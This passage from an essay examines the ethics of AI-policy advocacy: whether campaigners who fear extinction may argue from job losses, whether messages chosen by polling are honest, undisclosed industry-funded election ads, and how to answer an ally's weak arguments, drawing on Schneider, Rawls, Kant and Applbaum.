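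Following Schneider, she should also say that her growth estimate comes from data and her estimate of catastrophe from judgement. Her expertise supports the first far more than the second. This care may help her keep her audience. *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* (Levy, 2001) reports Schneider as saying that twenty years earlier people would have called a "scientific advocate" a contradiction in terms, and that tolerance had since grown only up to a point.

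Her silence would do more damage if others copied it. In a group of ten economists, for example, five might expect a gain of 1 percent and five a gain of 7, for an average of 4. If three of the five pessimists support a pause and withhold their results, the average published estimate rises to about 5.3 percent. The public then overestimates the gains, although nobody has lied. Because a pause now appears to give up larger gains, the three may have harmed the policy they meant to protect.

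### A campaigner who fears extinction and talks about jobs

In message tests, warnings about jobs did well and warnings of extinction did badly, so campaigners have a reason to talk about jobs. A campaigner who privately expects AI to eliminate few jobs is lying if she warns of mass layoffs. More often, a campaigner will believe both warnings but care more about extinction.

Whether an advocate deceives anyone by arguing from job losses depends largely on what she asks for. If she thinks job losses alone would justify a pause, she gives her audience a reason she considers sufficient, as Rawls asks officials to do. If she thinks retraining would be the better remedy for layoffs, and wants a pause only because of the risk of extinction, she is recruiting people with an argument she considers inadequate.

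An advocate's recruits may not learn that her goal differs from theirs until a compromise is on offer. If a government offered generous wage insurance in exchange for the campaign dropping its demand for a pause, people who joined to protect their pay would want to accept, but she would refuse. They could fairly complain that they had given their names and money to a campaign with a different purpose.

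John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, has taken a more open approach. He told Transformer that extinction is his main concern and that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination", meaning people's worries about their children, data centres and work. Anyone who looks him up can learn his ultimate aim. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First adds that the issues share a cause, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. If he is right, talking about jobs addresses part of the same problem.

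An advocate speaking to a union could deal with most of the difficulty by saying that she fears AI could kill people, that the members fear it will take their jobs, and that a pause would help with both. The convergence theorists would regard this as a good basis for a shared policy. Stating her own fear might lose less support than campaigners expect, since conservatives in Engagious' dial tests rejected the catastrophe argument and still favoured the safety rules.

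Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, has a different, strategic objection to indirect arguments for AI regulation. He fears that a movement built on popular grievances would drop extinction from its demands and waste its experts' credibility. This gives advocates a selfish reason to be careful with claims about jobs, since experts who exaggerate them will find it harder to be believed about anything else.

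### Arguments chosen because they test well

Andrew Ng accuses his opponents of choosing arguments in this way. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He considers the merits of an argument against AI, but also whether the speaker's position is consistent or follows whatever worries the public at the time.

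He has a reasonable point about motives. A campaign that moves from extinction to water use to child safety as the polls change gives listeners little reason to think its organizers have studied any of them. He also argues that exaggerated fears can do lasting damage. He says oil companies spent years promoting fear of nuclear power, and that the coal and gas people burned instead led to millions of early deaths.

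But campaigners can believe the messages they test. A doctor who tests several leaflets on vaccination and prints the one patients find most convincing has done nothing wrong if every leaflet was true. A better test of sincerity is whether a campaign would withdraw a popular claim after learning that it was false. Ng also grants that AI-enabled warfare, job losses and harm to children are serious matters, so he can object only to campaigners raising them insincerely or one-sidedly, and a survey alone does not prove that they do.

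Ng also says that large AI developers stress danger to block free models that compete with theirs, and that businesses which hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it did not cause. He does not extend this criticism to campaigns for lighter regulation, though his standard fits them well. The White House has cited both high and low expectations of AI in opposing regulation, and some of Build American AI's advertisements made a campaign against state AI laws look like support for stricter rules.

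The election advertisements that never mentioned AI are harder to judge. Leading the Future praised one candidate for fighting Trump's movement and another for belonging to it. Both statements may have been accurate, but the network cannot have supported the two candidates for those opposite reasons, and the advertisements left out its actual reason, AI policy.

Defenders could say that everyone knows interest groups do this, but by Applbaum's first pair, voters who expect to be misled have not thereby agreed to it. More plausibly, defenders could say that voters learned something true and relevant about the candidates, and that a union might also praise a friendly candidate's record on schools. Yet a voter who knew that the AI industry had paid for the ad might reasonably have asked what the industry hoped to get in return.

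Kant's test suggests imagining the same advertisement with a closing line saying that its sponsors want lighter regulation of AI. If the advertisement would work as well as before, the sponsors have little to hide. If they left AI out because the line would have ruined the effect, they depended on voters not knowing their purpose. The campaigner who talks about jobs does better, because the threat to jobs, unlike a candidate's loyalty to Trump, is at least a reason for or against the AI policy she wants.

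Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, ran the same kind of advertisements and has no better excuse. Its spending might do the public more good if its cause is good, but the voters who saw its advertisements knew no more about what they were helping to decide.

### An ally's weak argument

A safety advocate described the last of these dilemmas in a post on an online forum. He had left his job to work on the danger that AI will help ordinary people create pandemics, and he worries about surveillance and AI in charge of critical systems. He is inclined to favour new technology. He takes some popular complaints about AI seriously, such as unemployment, fraud and cheating at school, but finds several others unconvincing, including those about its energy and water use, unreliability and effect on art.

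Like him, the people who make the weak complaints want AI to slow down. Successful movements usually contain people with very different values, and correcting an ally in public may help their shared opponents. But he thinks reflexive objections to building things have done great harm to housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and he does not want to encourage the habit. He decided to keep objecting to arguments that seem wrong to him while trying harder to stress where he agrees.

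One reader replied that if he wants people to make good decisions, he could find easier ways to help than persuading someone who already roughly agrees with him. That is a fair point about how he uses his time. Nobody has a duty to correct every mistake on the internet, and staying silent about a stranger's remark on water use doesn't deceive anyone.

If an advocate shares a platform with an ally who makes a weak claim, or signs a joint letter that contains it, the audience will take his silence about the claim as endorsement. The same is true if he stays silent when a journalist asks whether the claim is right. He can answer that he supports the policy for a different reason and still remain in the coalition. He could also raise the error with the ally in private first, so that she can fix it before an opponent finds it.

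An advocate has more reason to speak up about a weak argument when it would lead to a different policy. Someone who opposes data centres because of their water use may be satisfied with better cooling or a move to a wetter region, and neither would make a pandemic less likely. If an advocate who left his job to prevent a pandemic lets her argument stand because it is popular, he may help to win a law that does nothing about that danger.
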